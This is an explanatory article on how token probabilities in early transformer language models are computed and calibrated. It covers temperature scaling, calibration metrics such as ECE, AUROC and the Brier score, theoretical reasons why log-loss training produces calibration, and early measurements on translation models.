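# Calibration of token probabilities in early transformer language models, and whether it is self-knowledge

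## What are token probabilities, and what does it mean for them to be calibrated?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a piece of text continues. It outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. When people ask the model a question, these probabilities can also be used to estimate whether its answer is right. If 70% of the probability is on the answer, an observer may take 70% as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise for other confidence levels.

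Between 2018 and 2022, researchers measured this agreement in early transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all present language models. They found it to be close in some models and question formats and poor in others. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic also treated good calibration as a first step towards self-knowledge. They argued that a model with calibrated answers to questions such as "do you know the answer to this?" must know something about what it knows. The strength of that argument depends on what the probabilities refer to and what calibration doesn't measure.

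### From text to probabilities

Before a model processes text, a fixed routine cuts it into tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one is split into several ("recalibration" might become "re", "cal" and "ibration"). The model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can read and produce, typically tens of thousands. The model turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, where each token's list can be updated with information from other tokens. An output layer then gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit.

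Logits can be any numbers, negative ones included. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. For a token *i* with logit *z*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential turns every logit into a positive number, and the division makes these numbers add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as probable.

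A toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens might read the text "The capital of Australia is" and give "Canberra" a logit of 2, "Sydney" 1 and "Melbourne" 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

Temperature is a number *T* that divides all the logits before the softmax. At *T* = 1 nothing happens. Lower values sharpen the distribution and higher ones flatten it:

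| Token | Logit | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| Sydney | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

As *T* approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token. As *T* grows without limit, each token's probability approaches an equal share, here one third. The ranking of the tokens stays the same throughout.

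Most users know temperature as a setting that makes generated text more or less varied. Its use in calibration goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a Cornell University study that mostly concerned image classifiers. The paper's method, temperature scaling, takes a trained network and a held-out set of examples with known answers, then picks the one value of *T* that minimises the negative log likelihood on that set (the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer). The same *T* then applies to every prediction. This changes the network's confidence but not which option ranks highest, so accuracy stays the same. An overconfident network gets a *T* above 1. For one 110-layer image classifier, temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%. Because it flattens or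 sharpens every distribution together, it cannot help much with a model that is overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another.

### Two events to check a probability against

An observer can compare the toy model's 66.5% with two different facts, which the literature does not always distinguish.

A token probability can be compared with how often people write the token or with whether the answer it gives is true. Of all the documents that contain the words "The capital of Australia is", some share continues with "Canberra", while others continue with "a planned city", "not Sydney", or, by mistake, "Sydney". If a quarter of writers made that mistake, 24.5% on "Sydney" would be an excellent forecast of the text. But "Sydney" is the wrong answer however many people write it, and calibration about the truth requires that answers given 66.5% be right about two times in three.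 A model could be well calibrated about text and badly calibrated about the truth, for instance on topics where a misconception is more common in print than the truth. Kadavath and colleagues list this among the limits of their study, which does not separate "the truth" from "what humans say".

When one token is the whole answer, as when a model has only to produce "A", "B", "C" or "D" for a multiple-choice question, the probability of that token is also the probability of the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a 2025 Apple paper by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, gives this as the setting where next-token calibration is meaningful for a whole response, and contrasts it with an open-ended question about the capital of France. The model may begin its answer to that question with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so a low probability on "Paris" as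 the first token may reflect only uncertainty about how the sentence will start.

The standard way to calculate the probability of an answer with several tokens is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.60 and then 0.95 gets 0.57. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, used this product for question answering and then divided it by the total over a list of candidate answers. If three candidates get 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the remaining 0.50 belongs to strings outside the list, and after division the candidates have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. These values only compare the candidates with each other, so they do not show whether all of them may be wrong.

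Multiplying token probabilities also penalises longer answers. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66, which is lower than a single token at 0.7, even though every token in the longer answer was more probable than the one in the shorter answer. Some researchers correct for this by taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens, which turns 0.66 back into 0.9. The result is a useful score, but it is no longer the probability of any event and may not behave like one.

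In all these cases the confidence is implicit, because an observer reads it from the output probabilities and the model hasn't stated it. Models can also state their confidence in words ("I am 80% sure"), and people infer confidence from hedging or refusal. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that these signals are not interchangeable, and that a model may be well calibrated on one and poorly on another. Unlike the other signals, token probabilities are always part of the model's output, so no prompt has to elicit them, although researchers still have to choose which tokens count as the answer.

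### Calibration defined and measured

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*, a fraction *p* of the predictions it makes with that confidence are correct. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) gives the example of 100 predictions at 0.7 confidence, of which 70 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so a single answer can't show that 0.7 was the correct confidence for it. The same model may be calibrated on trivia but not on arithmetic, so calling a model calibrated means that it is calibrated on particular questions, asked in a particular way.

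Researchers cannot check calibration directly, because confidence is continuous and a finite test may not contain two answers with exactly the same confidence. They therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. Points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated, below it if the model is overconfident, and above it if the model is underconfident. As Guo and colleagues note, the basic diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large dip may reflect only a few answers.

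Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps, each weighted by its bin's share of the *n* answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B* with subscript *m* is the set of answers in bin *m*, and the vertical bars around the difference drop its sign. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its confidence takes only four values:

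| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.35 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.05. The model got 70 answers right with a mean confidence of 0.75, so it is mildly overconfident.

A hundred answers are too few to tell whether the model is miscalibrated. In the bottom row, perfect calibration would predict 3.5 right answers, and chance alone could easily produce 2. ECE counts chance gaps in either direction as error, so it is biased upwards on small samples. A perfectly calibrated model with its confidence spread over these same four values would have an average ECE of about 0.06 on a hundred answers, slightly more than the model in the table. On ten thousand answers, the average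 would fall to about 0.006. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many questions it was computed from.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a second model gives 50 answers at confidence 0.62, of which 39 are right, and 50 at 0.78, of which 31 are right. The model is right more often when it is less confident. With ten equal bins between 0 and 1, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.16, so ECE is 0.16. With five bins, they share one bin where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so ECE is zero. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues describe this kind of cancellation in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), a critique of the metric from Google. Narrower bins reduce the cancellation, but each holds fewer answers, so its measured accuracy is noisier. They also note that neural networks tend to give confidences close to 1, so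 one or two of the ten or twenty equal-width bins usually determine the result. To address this, they set the boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with equal counts.

When a question has several options, each gets a probability, and an ECE can count all of them or only the highest. The convention is to count only the highest, which ignores how good the model's second and third choices are. A doctor weighing possible diagnoses would want to know that. Counting every option dilutes the error, because most wrong options get tiny probabilities that can hardly be off by much. Kadavath and colleagues include all options in their calibration charts but only the top one in their ECE, and they note that the top-only figure is larger. So an ECE of 0.03 in one paper and 0.05 in another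 doesn't necessarily mean that the first model is better calibrated.

### What calibration misses

A third model answers the same 100 questions, also gets 70 right, and assigns every answer a confidence of 0.70. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its ECE is exactly 0, better than that of the model in the table. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use this case to distinguish calibration from usefulness, since the model is perfectly calibrated but its confidence scores don't indicate which answers are wrong. Reaching this score requires only one fact about the model, its average accuracy, which a person could supply after looking at the results.

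The missing property is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is plotted across all possible confidence thresholds. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes AUROC in terms of a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. Confidence assigned at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

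The model in the table gave 70 right and 30 wrong answers, which make 2,100 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,381 pairs, and the two are tied in 448. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (1,381 + 224) / 2,100, or 0.76. For the model that always assigns 0.70, every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.5. Someone who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.9 from the first model gets 40 answers, 90% of them right. With the constant model, any threshold accepts either all the answers or none.

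A model can also be miscalibrated even though its confidences perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. If it gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.98 to each wrong one, its AUROC is 1, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. But all the answers it gives 0.98 are wrong, when about 98% of them should be right.

The Brier score, which the meteorological statistician Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

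$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a constant prediction of 0.5 on yes-or-no outcomes scores 0.25. The Brier score is a "proper scoring rule", meaning that if an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.70 gets the best expected score. ECE lacks this property. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input, predicts the overall class frequencies for every case and still reaches an ECE of zero.

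On the hundred answers, the Brier score reverses the ranking that ECE gave. The model with four confidence levels scores 0.169 and the constant model 0.21. Each score is the sum of a part due to miscalibration and a part that would remain after perfect recalibration. These parts are 0.004 and 0.165 for the first model, and 0 and 0.21 for the constant model. The first model scores better because its advantage in discrimination outweighs its slight miscalibration. A single Brier score isn't enough to determine the size of each part, and a model can get a low score largely because its questions are easy. Careful studies therefore report more than one measure.

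Temperature scaling adjusts calibration, but a fitted temperature can also change discrimination a little, for better or worse. Sarfati and colleagues write that it leaves AUROC unchanged because it rescales every confidence without altering the order. That is true for the yes-or-no predictions of correctness in their study, but it can fail with three or more options. For example, if one question has option probabilities of 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18, and another has 0.60, 0.40 and almost 0, the first question's top answer has the higher confidence at *T* = 1. At *T* = 2 its confidence falls to 0.49 and the other's falls to 0.55, which reverses the order. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports experiments in which temperature scaling improved both discrimination and calibration, with confidence measured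 for the meaning of an answer.

### The early transformer models

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and the early period of calibration research runs from then to the large models of 2022. Models from this period fall into three families, and "confidence" means something slightly different in each.

Encoder models, the best known of which is Google's BERT (2018), read a whole passage at once and learn by filling in blanked-out words. To apply one to a task, researchers normally add a small output layer and train the network further on labelled examples. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting model as an embedding layer for the tokens, a stack of attention blocks, and an output layer with a softmax over the task's classes. The model's confidence is the largest class probability.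 Desai and Durrett's BERT, for example, assigned probabilities to labels such as "the first sentence implies the second", so its probabilities concerned whether a label was correct, not how often words occur in text.

Encoder-decoder models such as T5 (2019), also from Google, read the input with one half of the network and write an answer token by token with the other. Decoder models, such as OpenAI's GPT series (from 2018), have only the writing half and predict each token from the ones before it. Jiang and colleagues tested T5, GPT-2 and BART, another encoder-decoder model, as plain generators of text. They calculated a model's confidence in an answer by multiplying its token probabilities, which makes the result sensitive to the answer's wording and length.

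By 2022, decoder models had grown by orders of magnitude. Desai and Durrett's BERT had 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Kadavath and colleagues studied decoder models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most of their results concern base models, which are trained only to predict text, with no further training as assistants. In a base model, the confidence in a lettered answer is an ordinary next-token probability, the same kind the model computes when it predicts the next token of a novel or a train timetable.

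## Why would training on text make the probabilities calibrated?

To train a base model, a program runs it on human-written text and adjusts its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to each actual next token, given the preceding text. No step checks whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, but calibration can still arise because of how the program scores each prediction.

### Log loss and true frequencies

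The score is the log loss, which researchers also call cross-entropy. It is the same negative log likelihood that temperature scaling minimises, here averaged over all the tokens in the text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

*yₜ* is the token at position *t*, and the expression after the bar stands for all the tokens before position *t*. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if the model gives the actual token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 4.61 if it gives 0.01.

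Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of the texts with a certain opening continue with token A and the other 30% with token B. If a model gives A a probability of *q* and B the rest, its expected loss is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*):

| Probability given to A | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The slope of this expression, −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = 0.7, so the true frequency gives the lowest loss. Some other reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the loss were 1 minus the probability of the actual token, its expected value would be 0.7 − 0.4*q*, which is lowest at *q* = 1. Training on that loss would push all the probability onto A, and the model's confidence would no longer match how often A occurs.

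The same holds for a vocabulary of any size. If *p\** is the true distribution of the next token and *p* is the model's, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_k p^*_k \log p_k \;=\; -\sum_k p^*_k \log p^*_k \;+\; \sum_k p^*_k \log\frac{p^*_k}{p_k}$$

The first part is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable the text is. No model can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's. Because ln *x* is never more than *x* − 1 and equals it only at *x* = 1, the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. In the table, the entropy is 0.611, so a model that gives A a probability of 0.90 has a divergence of 0.154.

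According to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on detecting language models' errors, minimising log loss fits the model to the distribution of its training data, so its confidence is calibrated when the data are representative of the task.

No real model reaches the minimum loss, however. Most openings of more than a few words occur only once in a training corpus, so the corpus doesn't show how often each continuation follows them, and the model has to generalise from similar passages. A low loss doesn't guarantee calibration either, since the remaining divergence from the true distribution could be systematic overconfidence. An explanation of calibration in real models therefore has to apply to models whose predictions still differ from the true probabilities.

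### Rescaling an imperfect model

Such an explanation starts from a weaker condition, that no simple change to the model's probabilities would lower its loss. The simplest change is to multiply every logit by one number, β, the inverse of the temperature *T*. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), a mathematical study of temperature scaling, derives how this changes the loss.

After rescaling, the log probability of the actual token *y* is β times its logit, minus log *Z*, where *Z* is the sum of the exponentials of all the rescaled logits. The derivative of log *Z* with respect to β is the mean logit, weighted by the model's probabilities. For a single prediction, the derivative of the loss is therefore this weighted mean minus the logit of the actual token. Rewriting the logits in terms of log probabilities makes log *Z* cancel, and averaging over all predictions gives

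$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\bigl(\text{average loss} - \text{average predictive entropy}\bigr)$$

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the model's own distribution, which equals the average loss the model would have if the next token really came from that distribution. If the actual average loss is higher, the model is overconfident, the derivative is positive, and a lower β (a higher temperature) would reduce the loss. If it is lower, the model is underconfident and sharper probabilities would help. When no rescaling helps, the average loss equals the average entropy, and the model's uncertainty is right on average even if many of its predictions are poor.

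The toy model that gave Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% has a predictive entropy of 0.832. Suppose the texts continue with these words 55%, 30% and 15% of the time. The model's average loss is then 1.008, which is higher than its predictive entropy, so it is overconfident. The temperature that minimizes the loss is about 1.56, which changes the probabilities to 55.4%, 29.2% and 15.4%. At that temperature the loss and the predictive entropy are both 0.975.

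An ordinary transformer doesn't need a separate temperature setting to make this correction. Its logits are weighted sums of the last layer's outputs, so making all the weights 10% larger makes every logit 10% larger. Once training has settled at a minimum of the loss, rescaling the logits can't lower the loss further. Guo and colleagues reached the same condition another way, by showing that the temperature-scaled distribution has the highest entropy of all those in which the probability-weighted mean logit equals the mean logit of the true class.

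Equality on average is a weak form of calibration. A model that is overconfident about chemistry and underconfident about sport can satisfy it if the two errors cancel. Ruling this out requires applying the same reasoning to adjustments that vary between predictions.

### Adjusting each level of confidence

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that a model predicting yes-or-no outcomes is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for replacing each confidence value with another would lower its expected loss. This holds for every strictly proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probability is the true one.

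A miscalibrated model can always lower its expected loss by correcting its probabilities. Suppose a model gives many statements a probability of 0.70 and 60% of them are true. Its expected loss on these statements is 0.696, and replacing 0.70 with 0.60 wherever it occurs would lower the loss to 0.673. If 70% of the statements had been true, any replacement would have raised the loss. This argument doesn't require the model to separate true statements from false ones, so a calibrated model can still be far from the lowest possible loss.

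Neural networks cannot make arbitrary replacements, such as turning 0.700 into 0.60 while leaving 0.701 alone. Błasiok and colleagues therefore also study smooth adjustments, which shift each logit by at most 4 and shift nearby logits by similar amounts. They call the largest reduction in loss available from such adjustments the post-processing gap, here *G*. They compare it with a smooth calibration error *E*, which takes the differences between outcomes and predictions and averages them with weights that vary smoothly with the logit. Using smooth weights avoids the arbitrary bin boundaries of ECE. For log loss, they prove that

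$$2E^2 \le G \le 4E$$

In the example with 0.70 and 60%, *E* is 0.10 and *G* is 0.023, just above the lower bound of 0.02. If smooth adjustments could save no more than 0.0002, *E* could be at most 0.01. The gap is therefore small if and only if calibration is good.

These theorems concern the expected loss over the whole population, and they do not show that a particular training run will make the gap small. That also requires a model flexible enough to represent the adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic regression, a simple model that fits an S-shaped curve. Half the cases are negative, spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1, where the groups overlap, the probability of a positive case is always 0.5. The best S-shaped curve rises through this region and predicts nearly 0.8 at an input of 0.9.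 Predicting 0.5 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss, so training moves away from it.

Deep networks are much more flexible, because a few extra layers can represent a smooth adjustment of the output. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that if such an adjustment could noticeably improve a well-trained network, training would probably have made it already. They present this as a heuristic and call the version about the usual training algorithm "informal and speculative".

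Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument from yes-or-no predictions to language models. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment from a corresponding family would reduce its loss. They assume, with only partial theoretical support, that base models already include every such reduction that is easy to learn. They are mainly interested in calibration over meanings, which depends on further conditions.

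*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to whole responses. It takes the set of all responses to which a model gives a probability above some threshold, multiplies those probabilities by a factor *s*, and rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. If *a* is the share of training text in this set and *b* is the total probability the model gives the set, the loss changes by −*a* log *s* + log(*sb* + 1 − *b*). The derivative at *s* = 1 is *b* − *a*, and the paper uses its absolute value, δ, as its measure of miscalibration.

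For example, if a model puts 80% of its probability on such responses but they make up only 75% of the training text, δ is 0.05 and a slightly lower *s* would reduce the loss. Training should therefore make δ small in any model that can approximate this rescaling. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a small δ is a weaker condition than a small ECE, because δ is measured at a single threshold. Even a model that gives every possible response the same probability has a δ of zero.

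### Text that the model writes itself

All these arguments concern predictions on text like the training text. Generating a long passage is a different setting, because each token the model produces becomes part of the context for the next one. During training, the context always came from a human author.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect in two transformers and two LSTMs, an older type of model. It compared each model's loss on human text with the entropy of the model's predictions far into text it had generated, and reported both as perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss or entropy, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. If a model generates text as predictable as human text, the two figures should agree.

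GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own text. The second figure is the average at the 700th generated word across more than 500 passages, each of which began with real text. Braverman and colleagues used *New York Times* articles for the human text because OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training or validation data. For a transformer trained on a standard news corpus, perplexity rose from 28.1 on human text to 34.7 on the model's own text.

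This drift is consistent with the temperature result. Training makes the average loss equal the average entropy when the context for both is human text, but Braverman and colleagues measured entropy on contexts the model had generated, where small errors in individual predictions can add up. In their worst-case example, a model matches a perfect one except that, at each token of a text of length *T*, it has a 1/*T* chance of switching permanently to random words. Its average error per token on human text is small, but about 63% of the long texts it generates will have switched by the end.

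In principle, a single temperature applied to the probabilities of whole texts would correct the drift without raising the loss, since the derivative argument also works for whole texts. But this requires summing over every possible text, which is far too much to compute. A feasible approximation, which looks one token ahead, lowered the perplexity of one LSTM's generated text by almost 20 points.

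The drift has shrunk only slowly as models have grown. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested four families of base models, from about half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and programming solutions. The models' entropy rose as they generated up to 1,024 tokens, while their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. On the articles and stories, larger models drifted at much the same rate as smaller ones. Cao, Valiant and Liang estimate that reducing this error tenfold could take ten billion times as much data. The error fell faster with model size on code, for which their theory puts the figure at about a thousand times.

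Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to rare words and ideas. Human prose has so many of them that even a very large corpus contains many only once. A model may still generate one, and the unfamiliar context makes its next predictions less reliable. Lowering the temperature below 1 reduced the entropy of the generated text but raised the loss on human text, as expected if the models were already close to the best temperature for predicting it.

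Drift matters less when the answer is a letter or a few words, as in most early calibration studies, because the model adds little of its own text to the context.

### What people write and what is true

Log loss compares the model's probabilities with the next token in a text, whether or not the text is correct. Suppose 70% of documents containing the words "The bull charges at the cape because of its" continue with "colour" and 30% with "movement". Movement is the correct explanation, because cattle see red poorly and charge at capes of other colours too.

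The model with the lowest expected loss gives "colour" a probability of 0.70, for a loss of 0.611. A model that gives the true answer 0.90 has an expected loss of 1.643, so training on these documents would move it towards the misconception. A probability of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated to the text, but it puts 70% confidence in a false answer. On a hundred questions of this kind, the ECE would be 0 when measured against what people write and 0.70 when measured against the truth.

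Whether a model calibrated about text is also calibrated about the truth depends on how often the majority answer is right. Suppose 70% of writers agree on the answer to each of a hundred questions, and the majority is right on 70 of them. A model that reproduces these frequencies is 70% confident in the majority answer and right 70% of the time, so it is calibrated about the truth even though it repeats the majority's mistake on the other 30 questions. If the majority were right on 95 questions, the same model would be underconfident. Log loss doesn't enforce any particular relation between popularity and truth. Kalai and colleagues note that large training corpora often contain many factual errors, which base models may reproduce.

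A calibrated model can produce falsehoods even when its training text contains none. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove this for what they call arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other information. If a model's training provided no information about a person's birthday, the best it can do is give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. Those probabilities are calibrated, but any date the model generates will almost certainly be wrong.

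Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Some models avoid such errors, for example by always answering "I don't know", but these models no longer match the training text and so have a large δ.

The next token matches the correct answer more often in exams than in most other text. In a document that prints a question, four lettered options and the word "Answer", the next token is usually the letter of the correct option, because people who publish exams check their answer keys. If 98% of the keyed answers are right, the next letter is wrong for only 2% of the questions. The sentence about the bull might end in "colour" in most stories but have "movement" as the keyed answer in a biology quiz. A model can be calibrated on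 both kinds of text because its probabilities depend on the context.

The remaining uncertainty in an exam comes mostly from the model's limits. Suppose a model can rule out two of the four options on some group of questions but cannot distinguish between the other two, each of which is correct half the time. Log loss is lowest when the model assigns each a probability of 0.5. Whichever one it picks, it will be right on about half of these questions, which matches its confidence.

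This reasoning works best when exam questions are common in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues note that calibration on a particular test requires that the model have no easy way left to improve on that kind of question, which they consider plausible if such questions are a reasonable share of the training data. If they made up only one token in a million, answering with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy would add about 0.00000002 to the average loss, so training would do little to correct the overconfidence.

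Unusual questions can cause errors for a related reason. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training text and lead some models to answer incorrectly.

### Repeated training on a small dataset

Training lowers the loss on examples the model has seen, while calibration concerns new ones. In large-scale training on text, the loss is similar on both. Błasiok and colleagues note that many language models go through their training data only once, so the model predicts each passage before its parameters have been adjusted to it. An adjustment that improves the training loss will therefore normally improve the loss on new text.

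A few thousand labelled examples, used many times, are a different case. After enough passes, a large network may classify all of them correctly. From then on, making every logit larger always lowers the training loss, because no mistakes remain for overconfidence to make worse. Suppose a network chooses between two labels with a confidence of 0.90 every time. It is right on all its training examples and on 90% of new ones:

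| Logits multiplied by | Confidence | Training loss | Loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.452 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.661 |

In the first row, the network is perfectly calibrated on new examples. Further training would move it down the table, where its accuracy on new examples stays at 90% while its confidence approaches 100%. By the temperature formula, larger logits would reduce the training loss, because that loss (0.105 in the first row) is below the predictive entropy (0.325). On new examples, the loss equals the entropy, so the logits should stay as they are.

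Guo and colleagues observed this overfitting in an image classifier. As training continued, the classifier's log loss on held-out images began to rise and the entropy of its predictions fell. Temperature scaling lowered the loss and raised the entropy again. Błasiok and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why image classifiers of that generation were poorly calibrated. Many later classifiers, trained on far larger datasets, are better calibrated.

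GPT-2 and later decoder models could answer questions after training only on text prediction, while BERT's class probabilities came from further training on labelled examples, usually in several passes. A proper loss did not guarantee that BERT's class probabilities were calibrated, so researchers had to measure their calibration on held-out data.

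## What did the first measurements on transformers find, from 2018 to 2021?

Earlier work on image classifiers gave researchers reason to expect transformers to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues had compared LeNet, a 5-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer network from 2016 on small colour images from 100 categories. The deeper network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. On a similar dataset with 10 categories, the ECEs were much closer, at 4.6% and 3.0%. When Guo and colleagues varied one design choice at a time, ECE rose with the number of layers and with their width. This surprised them because a 2005 study had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks.

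The text classifiers tested in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) were recurrent networks and networks that average word vectors, not transformers, and their ECEs ranged from 0.9% to 8.0%. Later writers have sometimes missed this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), for example, cites the paper as evidence of overconfidence in modern networks "including transformers". The studies that did measure transformers between 2018 and 2021 reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

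### Next-token probabilities in translation

Studies of translation models came closest to testing token probabilities in the strict sense. Each probability depends on the source sentence and the translation so far, so researchers can compare the probabilities with the tokens human translators used.

*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) studied models at Facebook that translated English into French and German. These were convolutional networks, an older design than the transformer, but they learned from the same log loss. In one experiment, the researchers chose ten words and replaced every occurrence in the training translations with one of two substitutes, at a rate they controlled. They trained a new model on the altered data and counted the substitutes in its output. Translations sampled from the model's probabilities reproduced the rate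 closely, so the model had learned the right frequencies. Beam search, which looks for the most probable translation, distorted them by overusing the more common substitute.

Ott and colleagues also tested whole sentences. For each source sentence, they collected 200 probable translations, added up their probabilities and checked whether the human translation was among them. The 200 translations held 22.4% of the model's probability on average, much more for short sentences and less for long ones. Across this range of totals, the total probability matched the share of human translations that appeared in the sets.

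The model was less well calibrated on individual sentences, because it spread its probability over too many of them. Ott and colleagues compared pairs of translations of the same sentence using BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many words and phrases two texts share. Pairs of human translations into French scored 44.5, while pairs sampled from the model scored 28.6. An experiment with faulty data showed how a model can spread its probability too widely and still be well calibrated on sets of sentences. The researchers replaced a known share of the training translations with untranslated copies of the source. When that share was small, the model produced too few exact copies, but the rate was right once near-copies were counted as well. Some of the probability that belonged to the exact copy had gone to similar sentences, so the total for the group was still correct.

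Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, measured ECE for six translation models, one transformer and five LSTMs. At each position they gave the model the human translation up to that point and compared its probabilities with the translator's next token. Their version of ECE covers the whole vocabulary and weights each token by its probability. The transformer had the lowest ECE, at 2.9%, and the highest was 9.8%. All five LSTMs were overconfident. In the highest confidence bin of the worst one, which translated English into Vietnamese, mean confidence was 98% and accuracy was 82%.

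The transformer was slightly underconfident, probably because it was trained with label smoothing, a change to the loss. Ordinary log loss gives the actual next token a target probability of 1. Label smoothing lowers that target to 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among all the other tokens. The loss is then lowest when the model's probabilities match the average target. A token that comes next 70% of the time has an average target of about 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, and a token that is certain to come next has a target of 0.90. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would be underconfident by up to ten percentage points. The transformer was less underconfident than that, presumably because repeated training on the same sentences raised its confidence.

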